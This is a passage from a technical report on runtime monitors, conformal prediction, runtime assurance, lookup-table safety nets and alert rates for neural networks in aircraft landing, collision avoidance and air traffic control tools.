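2. Keep only the values from correct detections.
3. Sort these into groups of similar values.
4. For each group, store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These limits form a box.
5. In operation, raise an alarm if the new values lie outside every box.

Suppose that in one group, the first neuron ranges over 1–3 and the second over 4–6, while in another group they range over 7–9 and 0–2. The pair (2, 5) is inside the first box, but (2, 1) is outside both, although each of its values occurs in a correct detection. The check takes only a few comparisons and doesn't require retraining the network.

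*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) looks for recognisable features instead. It breaks down the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to features such as runway edges and threshold markings. The monitor starts from a negative score, adds a positive weight for each useful pattern in the image, and accepts the network's answer if the total is high enough. This addresses the problem that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when the features the network needs are missing.

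With 34 of the patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random good image scored higher than a random bad one 96% of the time. If both kinds of score were normally distributed with equal spread, detecting 95% of the bad images would still mean rejecting about 20% of the good ones. The bad images were easy cases, cropped so that all four runway corners were out of view. Detecting missing corners is simpler than detecting that the network has put a visible corner in the wrong place.

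### Results on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured their monitors against the network's actual errors. They ran a small runway detector on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. With a strict IoU threshold of 0.7, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. Besides the position check and the box monitor, they used an image check that measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected images whose values were extreme by the standards of the training set. They reported their results as shares of all images, which convert into the following rates:

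| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | All images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position (ODD) | 23% | 20% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% | 17.7% |

The position and image checks did barely better than chance, since discarding a fifth of the images at random would also remove about a fifth of the errors. The box monitor did about twice as well as chance. All three together removed half of the errors, but mainly because they discarded 41% of the images. The error rate among the accepted images was only slightly lower than among all images.

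The position check is meant to enforce the declared domain, so it works as intended when it rejects an image outside that domain, even if the network would have handled it correctly. Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use. If errors were rarer in service, there would also be far more false alarms for each true one. At one error in 100,000 images, the box monitor's rates would give about 42,000 false alarms for each true one.

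They then degraded the same images with simulated fog, blur, noise and brightness changes, each at three strengths. Some of the results, converted in the same way:

| Degradation | Network errors | Image check: wrong / correct answers rejected | Box monitor: wrong / correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
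| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Random noise, small | 32% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Random noise, large | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image check detected noise almost perfectly, but it did not reliably detect the network's errors. In medium fog, the network was still right about 74% of the time, and the check rejected most of these correct answers. That may be an acceptable precaution if fog is rare and outside the domain, but fog would be a poor reason to reject images at an airport where it is common. Frosted blur is more worrying, because it nearly doubled the network's errors while the check rejected no more images than usual.

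Under heavy noise, the box monitor rejected a far larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that it checks the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway.

Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor has to be very complex to recognise faults, putting that complexity into the main system instead would probably make the main system more reliable. The results above support this argument when the monitor is trained. The argument is weaker for a monitor that uses separate information, such as radar or a runway's surveyed dimensions, because such a monitor can be much simpler than the network it checks.

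### Why high confidence is weak evidence

Most classification networks turn their scores $s_k$ into percentages with the *softmax* function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If a network scores two possible answers 2 and 0, its confidence in the first is 88%. Multiplying both scores by four raises that confidence to 99.97% without changing the answer. Ordinary training favors larger scores because they keep reducing the training error on examples the network already gets right.

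Unfamiliar inputs can produce even higher confidence. Along a straight line away from the training data, a ReLU network eventually becomes and stays linear, so the gap between two scores changes at a constant rate. The gap usually grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 100% for inputs unlike anything in the training set. Limits on the input values restrict this effect but don't remove it.

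Confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Cima and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks tended to be well calibrated in 2005 but more recent ones are not. Developers can correct this by using validation data to rescale the confidences, but the correction applies only to similar data. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) notes that a runway detector's confidence score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee. A low score is still a reason for caution, but a high score is little evidence that the output is right when the input is unlike the training data.

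### Disagreement between models

An *ensemble* consists of several models that process the same input. For a quantity such as a forecast altitude, the monitor can use the variance of their $M$ outputs:

$$u(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is their average. The idea is that training forces the models to agree on familiar inputs but leaves them free to differ elsewhere.

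In speech recognition, a second recogniser can check the flight level that the first one outputs. Suppose each gets 2% of digits wrong and therefore, as calculated earlier, about one level in 17. If their errors are independent and any wrong digit is equally likely, both output the same wrong level only once in about 7,500 calls. The monitor would also flag 5.9% of the levels that the first recogniser got right, because the second would get them wrong.

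Real errors are not independent. If static makes "five" sound like "nine", both recognisers may write "nine". If the second repeats the first one's mistake half of the time, one level in 34 is wrong without an alarm, which is half as many as with no monitor. Models trained on the same data can also share weaknesses, since the adversarial images made for one network also fooled separately trained copies. A developer therefore has to measure how often the models make the *same* error, which can't be worked out from their individual error rates.

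Information from outside the audio can break this link. Many transponders report the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot, and software can compare it with the transcript. A mismatch may mean that the recogniser transcribed the instruction wrongly or that the pilot misheard it, and both are worth a controller's attention.

### Does the answer fit the runway?

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, borrowed a plausibility check from satellite navigation, where receivers use surplus satellites to detect a faulty one. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates a standard deviation for each coordinate. The check has four steps:

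1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the four corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear from there.
3. Divide each remaining difference $r_i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
4. Square the results and add them up: $q=\sum_i(r_i/\sigma_i)^2$.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and orientation use six, leaving two degrees of freedom. If the errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, the probability that $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$ by chance is $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a false alarm rate of 1%, and 23 gives one in 100,000.

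These rates depend heavily on the network's estimates of its errors. Valentin, Katz and colleagues found that its estimated standard deviations had to be about 20% larger to match the validation data. Without that correction, the 1% false-alarm rate becomes about 4%, and the rate of one in 100,000 becomes about one in 3,000.

To test the check, they displaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, an error they had seen the network make. The values of $q$ for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is convincing for that type of fault, but they created the faults artificially and did not report a detection rate for the errors the network makes by itself.

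The check can't detect an error that looks like a change of viewpoint. If the network shifts all four corners ten pixels to the left, the result fits an aircraft pointing slightly further right, and $q$ stays small. A network that finds the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions would also pass. Valentin, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and bad weather or an unfamiliar runway could easily affect all four corners together.

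*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) extends the method. It uses an assumed type of fault, the alarm threshold and a permitted risk to calculate a bound on the position error. The system can compare this bound with the largest tolerable error for the landing, which makes it more useful to a pilot than a score such as $q$, although the bound still depends on the assumed faults.

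### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can put a margin around a network's output that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. It works with any model and doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed. Two of the competition's proof tools also use it to bound a network's output.

Suppose a developer wants a 95% margin for altitude forecasts and has 999 past forecasts that played no part in training. The developer calculates the size of each error and sorts them from smallest to largest. With $n$ errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

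$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

Here $k$ is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 600 feet, the software reports each new forecast as plus or minus 600 feet.

The proof is short. If the new forecast comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. Formally, the errors must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

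Zouzou and colleagues apply the method to runway boxes. The next stage of the landing system crops the image to the box, so the box must contain the entire runway. They divide the permitted miss rate equally among the four sides, so a total of 10% allows 2.5% per side. They then calculate a separate margin for each side, and the software moves the side outwards by that margin.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 90% of flights are level and 10% are climbing, a margin could contain the truth for 99% of level flights and only 59% of climbing ones and still achieve 95% overall. Guaranteeing a very small miss rate also takes a lot of data, because the formula gives a finite margin only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha-1$. For a miss rate of one in a billion, that is nearly a billion past forecasts.

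A fixed margin can't serve as an alarm either, because it is equally wide for every input. The developer can make the margin vary with the input by dividing each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty before sorting the errors. The software can then raise an alarm when the margin is too wide to confirm that two aircraft will stay apart.

The guarantee holds only if conditions stay the same. If the errors are normally distributed and double in size during a stormy month, the 95% margin contains the true value only 67% of the time, and the calculation does not show the drop. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this requirement "all too common". A tool can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a system's safety margins changes how the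 system behaves, and therefore the errors that the margins have to cover. The same could happen in air traffic control when controllers start to reroute aircraft because of a tool's forecasts.

Developers can restore the guarantee if they know how large the change could be. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a result by Barber and colleagues, which shows that if no event's probability changes by more than $\delta$, a margin calculated for $1-\alpha+\delta$ coverage still achieves $1-\alpha$. To get 95% coverage when $\delta$ is 3%, the developer uses the margin for 98%. If $\delta$ is 5% or more, no finite margin is guaranteed to be enough.

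When only the mix of inputs changes, for example towards more climbing flights, the developer can give more weight to past errors from similar inputs. For gradual drift, the developer can give more weight to recent errors. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes both corrections and their conditions. The weights for a changed mix must be correct, and the drift must be limited. A developer can estimate the weights and the drift for a new season's traffic, but hardly for a sensor fault that nobody has seen before.

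### Attackers who know about the monitor

Many published detectors of adversarial examples worked well against existing attacks and then failed once researchers designed attacks with the detector in mind. An attacker who knows the monitor can include it in the search. If $m(x')$ is the monitor's score and $\tau$ is its alarm threshold, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x'}\;\text{harm}(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x')\le\tau,\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

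For the box monitor, this means searching for an image that produces a wrong answer while keeping the internal values inside a box. The image check is hardly an obstacle, because a faint pattern of pixel changes need not alter average brightness or saturation much. Dario and colleagues say that internal monitors should catch adversarial images, but their experiments used only ordinary and degraded images.

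Even an attacker who knows nothing about the monitor's design can get past it by trial and error. If a monitor detects 95% of harmful inputs and the attacker can test variants on a copy of the monitor, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts will go undetected.

To test a monitor fairly, evaluators should therefore assume that the attacker knows the model, the monitor and the threshold, and searches for inputs that defeat all of them together. If the monitor uses steps with no useful gradient, such as the box monitor's yes-or-no comparison, evaluators should replace them with smooth approximations during the search. Otherwise the search may get stuck and miss inputs that would evade the monitor. Evaluators should also fix the false-alarm rate in advance, since a monitor can stop any attack by rejecting every input.

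The evaluation should allow the attacker to do anything physically possible. Someone who transmits false ADS-B messages can choose their content freely but can't choose when genuine radar echoes arrive. A check against radar therefore limits even an attacker who knows exactly how the check works, unless the attacker can also deceive the radar.

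## What should the system do when the model cannot be trusted?

An alarm helps only if something else can take over the task. This fallback may be a simpler control program, a table of known answers, a second model or a person. It must act in time and not fail for the same reason as the network. A simple program with an obviously safe action, such as stopping on a taxiway, can meet both conditions. Two networks trained on similar data often fail on the same inputs, and an air traffic controller who relies on a tool may notice its failure too late.

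### Taking over before the boundary

*Runtime assurance* pairs a network with a simple control program that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A monitor tracks how close the aircraft is to a limit it must not cross, and switches to the simple program while there is still time to stay within the limit. This monitor needs only the aircraft's position and movement, so it can catch a bad output whatever caused it. The monitors tested on runway images had to recognise pictures that would mislead a network, and they did this badly.

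In the taxiing simulations described earlier, a run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline. Suppose the aircraft drifts outwards at a speed $v$, the monitor and switch take a time $t$ to react, and the fallback then slows the drift at a constant rate $a$. If the measured position can be wrong by up to $e$, the monitor has to trigger the switch while the distance left to the limit is at least

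$$d = e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a drift of 2 metres per second, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a slowing rate of 1 metre per second squared and a position error of 1 metre, $d$ is 6 metres. The fallback must therefore take control when the aircraft is 4 metres from the centreline. If the aircraft drifts at half that speed, the fallback can wait until 7 metres. A trigger fixed at 7 metres would let the faster-drifting aircraft overshoot the limit by up to 3 metres.

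A monitor that triggers early may interrupt a network that is working properly. That would seldom happen here, because the undisturbed aircraft settled within about a metre of the centreline. But like the position check for landing, the monitor needs a source of position data other than the camera.

Collision avoidance needs much more room. The 500-foot sideways move calculated earlier takes about 10 seconds of strong turning at 200 feet per second, and a 2-second delay brings the total to 12 seconds. If an intruder is closing head-on at 400 feet per second, the fallback has to take over while the intruder is at least 4,800 feet away.

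### ASTM F3269

ASTM International has published a standard for this design, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the network or other unassured part the "complex function" and the fallback the "recovery function". It separates the bounds that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. In the taxiing example, the bound is 10 metres and the threshold is 4 metres. If the aircraft crosses the bound, the runtime assurance has failed, even if the network started the drift.

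Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea, which predates the standard, to a 1998 control design called the simplex architecture. They also explain that, under the standard, if the network's task requires the strictest assurance level, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet that level, but the network need not. The developer can also upgrade the network later with few changes to the original approval, which is useful for a model that needs retraining.

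The developer has to show that, at every operating point, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation there. The developer also has to decide when the network gets control back. If the network regained control as soon as the taxiing aircraft was back within 4 metres, control might switch back and forth, so a sensible rule could require the aircraft to stay within 2 metres for several seconds.

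*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace slides, 2020) claims that a learned component "may still contain surprises" without affecting safety. That is true only where a recovery function exists. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and an aircraft on approach can usually climb away. But when two aircraft are seconds from collision, no simple action is safe in every geometry.

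The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014 and which F3269 uses as an example. The system continually compares the path of an automatic pull-up with a terrain map. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 from a dive at more than 600 knots after the pilot had lost consciousness. By 2022, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

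The pilot is the unassured part of this system. Its service record shows that a late, automatic switch can work, but the ground is an easy hazard to predict because it doesn't move. For neural networks, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned test in which a network would fly an aircraft in formation behind another. The test aircraft's own safety trips would back up the first switch, and the pilots would take over in any unforeseen condition. The plan has no flight results, but its several layers suggest that the designers did not want to depend heavily on any single one.

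### Networks with a table of exceptions

For ACAS Xu, the fallback can be part of the original lookup table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the networks need one. They compared five of the 45 networks with the table at every grid point. The networks agreed with the table at 92% to 99% of the points where it gives "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where it advises a turn. Many of the differences may be harmless, since neighbouring advisories often have similar costs. But Bak and Tran (2022) analysed complete encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and concluded that the compressed system was unsafe.

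Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed to keep the table's answers wherever a network might be wrong. They called this part of the table a Safety Net. Their method used the 304,000 boxes mentioned earlier, each with neighbouring grid points as its corners:

1. Use proof tools to find every advisory that the network could give inside a box.
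2. Accept the box if the table also gives each of these advisories at one of its corners.
3. Otherwise, store the table's entries for that box.
4. In operation, use the stored entries if the encounter lies in a stored box, and the network if it doesn't.

This covers all the points inside a box as well as its corners, but if the corners have different advisories, the network is allowed to give any of them anywhere in the box. The table gives a single advisory in about 87% of the boxes, so this leeway affects only the other 13% or so. Fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second is a larger limitation.

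In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) based an argument for approval on this design. They treat the table as the specification, so a system that always agrees with the table meets its requirements.

In August 2026, the German Aerospace Center published a simpler method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Its researchers ran their networks at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. They did this for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified open-source systems that advise turns and climbs.

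| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

A more compact file format would reduce the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB. Each answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and the system needs only one a second. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same grid points. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is acceptable here because the networks only have to reproduce a finite table, and the list of exceptions covers every remaining error. Even a poor network, combined with a longer list, would therefore give the correct answer at every grid point.

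### What "100% correct" covers

Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point. The German system rounds each encounter to the nearest one, and its guarantee of 100% correct answers applies to the rounded encounter. At long range, the HCAS grid points are 8,000 feet and 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the range by up to 4,000 feet and each angle by up to 4.5 degrees. The 4,000-foot change is over ten times the ADS-B position limit of 304 feet.

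According to the same study, the original system interpolates the table's costs between grid points, and rounding to the nearest grid point can give a different advisory. Suppose the cost of "weak left" is 3 lower than that of "clear of conflict" at 21,000 feet and 1 higher at 25,000 feet. The advisory then changes at 24,000 feet with interpolation and at 23,000 feet with rounding. In HCAS, where two aircraft can close at 400 feet per second, rounding would delay the turn by 2.5 seconds, even though both methods match the table exactly at the grid points. Boniol and colleagues, however, say the original system rounds. Developers therefore have to agree on how to read the table between grid points before they can judge whether an advisory there is correct.

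Rounding also doesn't make a system locally robust. It removes the effect of small errors near a grid point, but halfway between two points, a one-foot error can change the selected entry and the advisory.

A full-size system may need too much storage. The German researchers estimate that covering all the speeds and ranges in the ACAS Xu standard on a similar grid would take 1.2 billion points per network, or 48 billion for 40 networks. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of these points, the system would need 168 million exceptions. At 21 bytes each (five inputs and an advisory), these would fill 3.5 gigabytes, while the flight management computer that the study uses for comparison has 512 megabytes. The tables used by Boniol and colleagues have a coarser grid of about 450 million points, and at the same error rate the exceptions would fill 33 megabytes. Whether the design is feasible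 therefore depends mostly on the size of the grid and on whether the error rate stays as low when speeds vary.

A developer who could check only a random sample would have only a statistical guarantee. If three million random points contained no uncorrected error, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one entry in a million is wrong. In a table of 48 billion entries, that allows up to 48,000 wrong ones. A camera system has no reference table, so it cannot use this kind of fallback.

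A filter can enforce rules instead of table entries. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a final stage that corrects the network's output whenever it breaks a stated rule. This guarantees that each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks obeys whichever of the ten *Reluplex* properties apply to it. But the *Reluplex* researchers later judged violations of one of these, property 2, acceptable.

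Boniol and colleagues found that some of the rules fail in the lookup tables. Properties 5 and 7 each fail in two of the five tables, so a filter that enforced them everywhere would overrule the reference tables. This contradicts *Reluplex* less than Boniol and colleagues suggest. *Reluplex* tested each property on a single network, for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for that case satisfies both.

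### Two networks that fail together

If no table or simple control program is available, a developer might run two different networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. If each fails on 0.1% of inputs and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. They usually fail together more often than that, even if two teams train them separately, because some inputs are harder for both networks.

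Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a network trained in a certain way fails on input $x$, and let $p$ be its average over all inputs. For two such networks,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(x)^2\big] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In each row below, each network fails on 0.1% of all inputs:

| Where the failures occur | Both networks fail |
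|---|---|
| Equally often on all inputs | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Only on the hardest 10%, where each fails 1% of the time | 1 in 100,000 |
| Only on the hardest 1%, where each fails 10% of the time | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only on the hardest 0.1%, where each always fails | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the second network adds nothing. Training data can cause this. If neither network was trained on images of snow-covered runways, both may miss one, even if they differ in design and starting weights. Networks also failed together when adversarial images made for one network fooled separately trained copies of it.

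Separately written versions of conventional software can also fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. They ran each version on a million tests, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data have an additional reason to fail together, because the data define much of what the networks are meant to do, as a specification does for a program.

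Measuring how much two networks' failures depend on each other takes many tests. About 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that one network fails on fewer than 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying the rates for two such networks gives one in a million after only 6,000 tests, but this assumes that the networks fail independently. Showing the same result without that assumption takes about 3 million tests of both networks together.

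The second channel is more useful if it relies on different information, such as a radar track used to check an ADS-B position. Using a different method also helps. A physical model of a climb and a network trained on past climbs may both be wrong about an unusually heavy aircraft, but the physical model won't fail just because the aircraft type was missing from the network's training set.

### The air traffic controller as fallback

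F3269 may also apply to ground systems, and ASTM envisages designs in which a person acts as the recovery function. The coverage rule should then apply to the person too. An air traffic controller is a valid fallback only when they can notice the problem, understand it and act before the aircraft get too close.

Control centres already have a conventional alert for the last part of this task. *Short-term conflict alert* (STCA) projects each aircraft's track ahead, typically by up to two minutes, and warns the controller if two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Air traffic specialists call such alerts "safety nets", but they are unrelated to the lookup tables above. STCA doesn't use the network's output, so it can warn of a conflict that a learned prediction tool missed.

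But STCA often uses the same surveillance data as the tool. Suppose the network misses one conflict in 1,000 and STCA misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss one conflict in 100,000. If bad surveillance data also cause both to miss one conflict in 10,000, the combined rate rises to about one in 9,000. A second source of positions would lower that rate much more than a better network would.

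False alarms can make people disable or ignore a warning. In 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. The FAA had restricted the low-altitude warning system there to prevent nuisance alerts, and American investigators named this as a contributing factor.

Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts from American en route centres. Nearly half were false, yet the study found no evidence that centres with more false alerts responded later to true ones or ignored them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. This is good evidence from real operations, but those centres had only about one false alert for each true one. The hypothetical monitor in the previous section raised about 1,000, and the study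 gives no reason to expect controllers to tolerate that many.

Over-reliance is harder to avoid because it grows when a tool works well. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid in a simulator. While the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When the aid missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than controllers who had worked without the aid. An estimate of a tool's benefit therefore has to account for the conflicts that people would have found without it but miss when they rely on it.

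The time available may also be very short. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his display. He noticed the conflict and told one crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. At 36 seconds, the aircraft's own collision avoidance system told that crew to climb. At 32 seconds, an audible short-term conflict alert sounded in the control room, but nobody there noticed it. The crew hadn't acknowledged the controller's instruction, so he repeated it at 29 seconds.

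The accident shows how several fallbacks can fail at once, although it involved no neural network. The maintenance weakened the alert while the controller was already overloaded, and his instruction contradicted the last automatic protection. Simulator trials of a new tool should therefore include its failure during busy periods and maintenance, and should measure the time until the aircraft starts to respond. Measuring only until the controller acknowledges the alarm would not show whether the fallback works, because the aircraft has not yet responded.

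### If the fallback is good enough, why use the network?

This objection is strongest for ACAS Xu. Irfan and colleagues note that in simulations, a network performed about as well as the table it replaced, so the main reason to use a network is to save memory. But Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables with *binary decision diagrams* instead, which find an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and store identical branches only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, for a total of about 12, and still gave the same advisory at every grid point. On one small embedded computer, the diagrams took 3 microseconds on average to give an answer, compared with 199 for a network.

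The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the costs. With several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each of them, so it needs more than the diagrams provide. Adding the costs would take about 15 more bits per entry and make the diagrams much larger. The original ACAS Xu networks output costs, which gives them an advantage when there are several intruders. The German networks don't output costs, because the researchers trained them on the best advisory alone. For encounters with a single intruder, the exact diagrams are the better choice on the published evidence.

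The objection is weaker when the fallback does less than the network. A taxiing aircraft that stops is safe but doesn't reach its gate. A controller can type a flight level, but a good speech recogniser saves that work on most calls. In such cases, the fallback only has to be safe for a short time, and the network provides the normal service. The developer can test whether the network is worth having by comparing the complete system with the fallback alone, including the effects of false alarms and missed errors.

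Manual control may stop being a safe fallback after the tool enters service. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft alone and 20 with a prediction tool, and managers raise the sector's limit to 20. If the tool then fails at a busy time, the controller has five aircraft too many, and reducing the traffic takes longer than switching off the tool. To keep the fallback safe, managers have to keep the limit near 15, or the centre needs a conventional tool that can support the other five.

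## What could a standard require of an air traffic control tool?

A standard could limit a tool's false alarms, missed conflicts and sensitivity to surveillance errors, and leave the training method to the developer. EASA's guidance leaves the figures for such limits to the applicant. The figures and requirements proposed here are for a hypothetical neural network that warns a controller when two aircraft are likely to come too close.

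### The hypothetical tool and a real one like it

The network processes one pair of aircraft at a time. From their positions, altitudes, speeds, headings and climb rates, it predicts the smallest horizontal distance between them in the next eight minutes while they are less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. If this distance is below 5 nautical miles (NM), the controller sees a warning. The centre's conventional short-term conflict alert (STCA) runs separately and warns up to two minutes ahead.

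Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, describe a similar tool, based on decision trees instead of a neural network, for a sector of the Zurich airspace above 35,500 feet. They trained and tested it on 2.8 million situations from 60,469 aircraft pairs, and shifted recorded flights in time to create losses of separation, which are rare in real traffic. The tool predicts the minimum distance between two aircraft and, separately, whether they will pass within 10 NM and 1,000 feet of each other.

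The yes-or-no prediction was 99% accurate, but only 5% of the situations were positive, so a tool that never raised an alert would have been 95% accurate. When the tool alerted only if both predictions agreed, almost none of its alerts were false, but it missed 16% of the positive situations. Of those it missed, 4.5% were actual conflicts.

The tool's output was also unstable, which the averages did not show. For 20.6% of the pairs, the yes-or-no answer changed at least once as the aircraft flew on. In one example, the predicted minimum distance jumped by up to 8 NM from one prediction to the next. The tool still passed the robustness check, which only compared the spread of its predictions with three standard deviations. Its errors grew as the aircraft neared their closest point, when prediction should be easiest. Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that one overall error figure is not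 enough and that EASA's W-shaped process should include an analysis over time.

They suggest averaging the last few predictions. Averaging five predictions made five seconds apart would reduce an isolated jump of 8 NM to 1.6 NM. It would also delay the output by about 10 seconds, which matters little for a prediction eight minutes ahead. It would not remove a persistent error.

### The alarm budget

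With $n$ aircraft in a sector, an update every $\Delta t$ seconds and a false-alarm rate of $f$ per evaluation, the number of false alarms per hour is

$$F=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{3600}{\Delta t}\cdot f .$$

Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs. If the network checks every pair every five seconds, it makes 75,600 evaluations an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 7.6 false alarms. If the sector has two genuine conflicts an hour and the network detects both, about four out of five warnings are false. Increasing traffic by a third, to 20 aircraft, makes 190 pairs and raises false alarms by 81%, to 13.7 an hour.

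However, a false alarm rate per evaluation is a poor basis for a requirement. It counts a lasting alarm again at each update, so if each false alarm lasts for six updates, the controller sees 1.3 separate alarms an hour instead of 7.6. The rate also falls when the tool evaluates many pairs that could never conflict. If only 10 of the 105 pairs are near enough to conflict and they cause all the false alarms, the rate among them is about 1 in 950. A standard should therefore limit the number of separate false alarms per hour in a sector at a stated traffic level.

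Developers can measure the false alarm rate with little recorded traffic. At two false alarms an hour, 100 hours would contain about 200, enough to determine the rate to within about 14% if the alarms are independent. The miss rate is harder to measure. To show that it is below 1%, the tool must detect about 300 conflicts without a miss, by the rule for tests without a failure. Controllers also resolve most conflicts early, so recordings seldom show what would have happened had they not intervened. Developers therefore have to reconstruct the original paths or create conflicts by shifting flights in time.

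EUROCONTROL and DSNA, the French air navigation service, ran recorded radar tracks from the Lyon area through a prototype conflict alert that had taken weeks to tune, and compared its alerts with those of the system already in use there. A standard could require the same comparison for a learned tool. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, an enhanced conventional alert had a false-alert rate 15% lower than the existing system's on real traffic, so a network should also be compared with the best conventional tool.

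### What rate can controllers work with?

The published studies don't give a limit in alarms per hour. EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for STCA ask air navigation services to keep false and nuisance alerts to "an effective minimum" that depends on local circumstances. A false alert, such as one caused by a radar reflection, doesn't correspond to a real situation. A nuisance alert follows the system's rules correctly but isn't useful to the controller.

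*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route centres or 44% of those in terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. None of these cases led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert. The study estimated that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisances or unnecessary.

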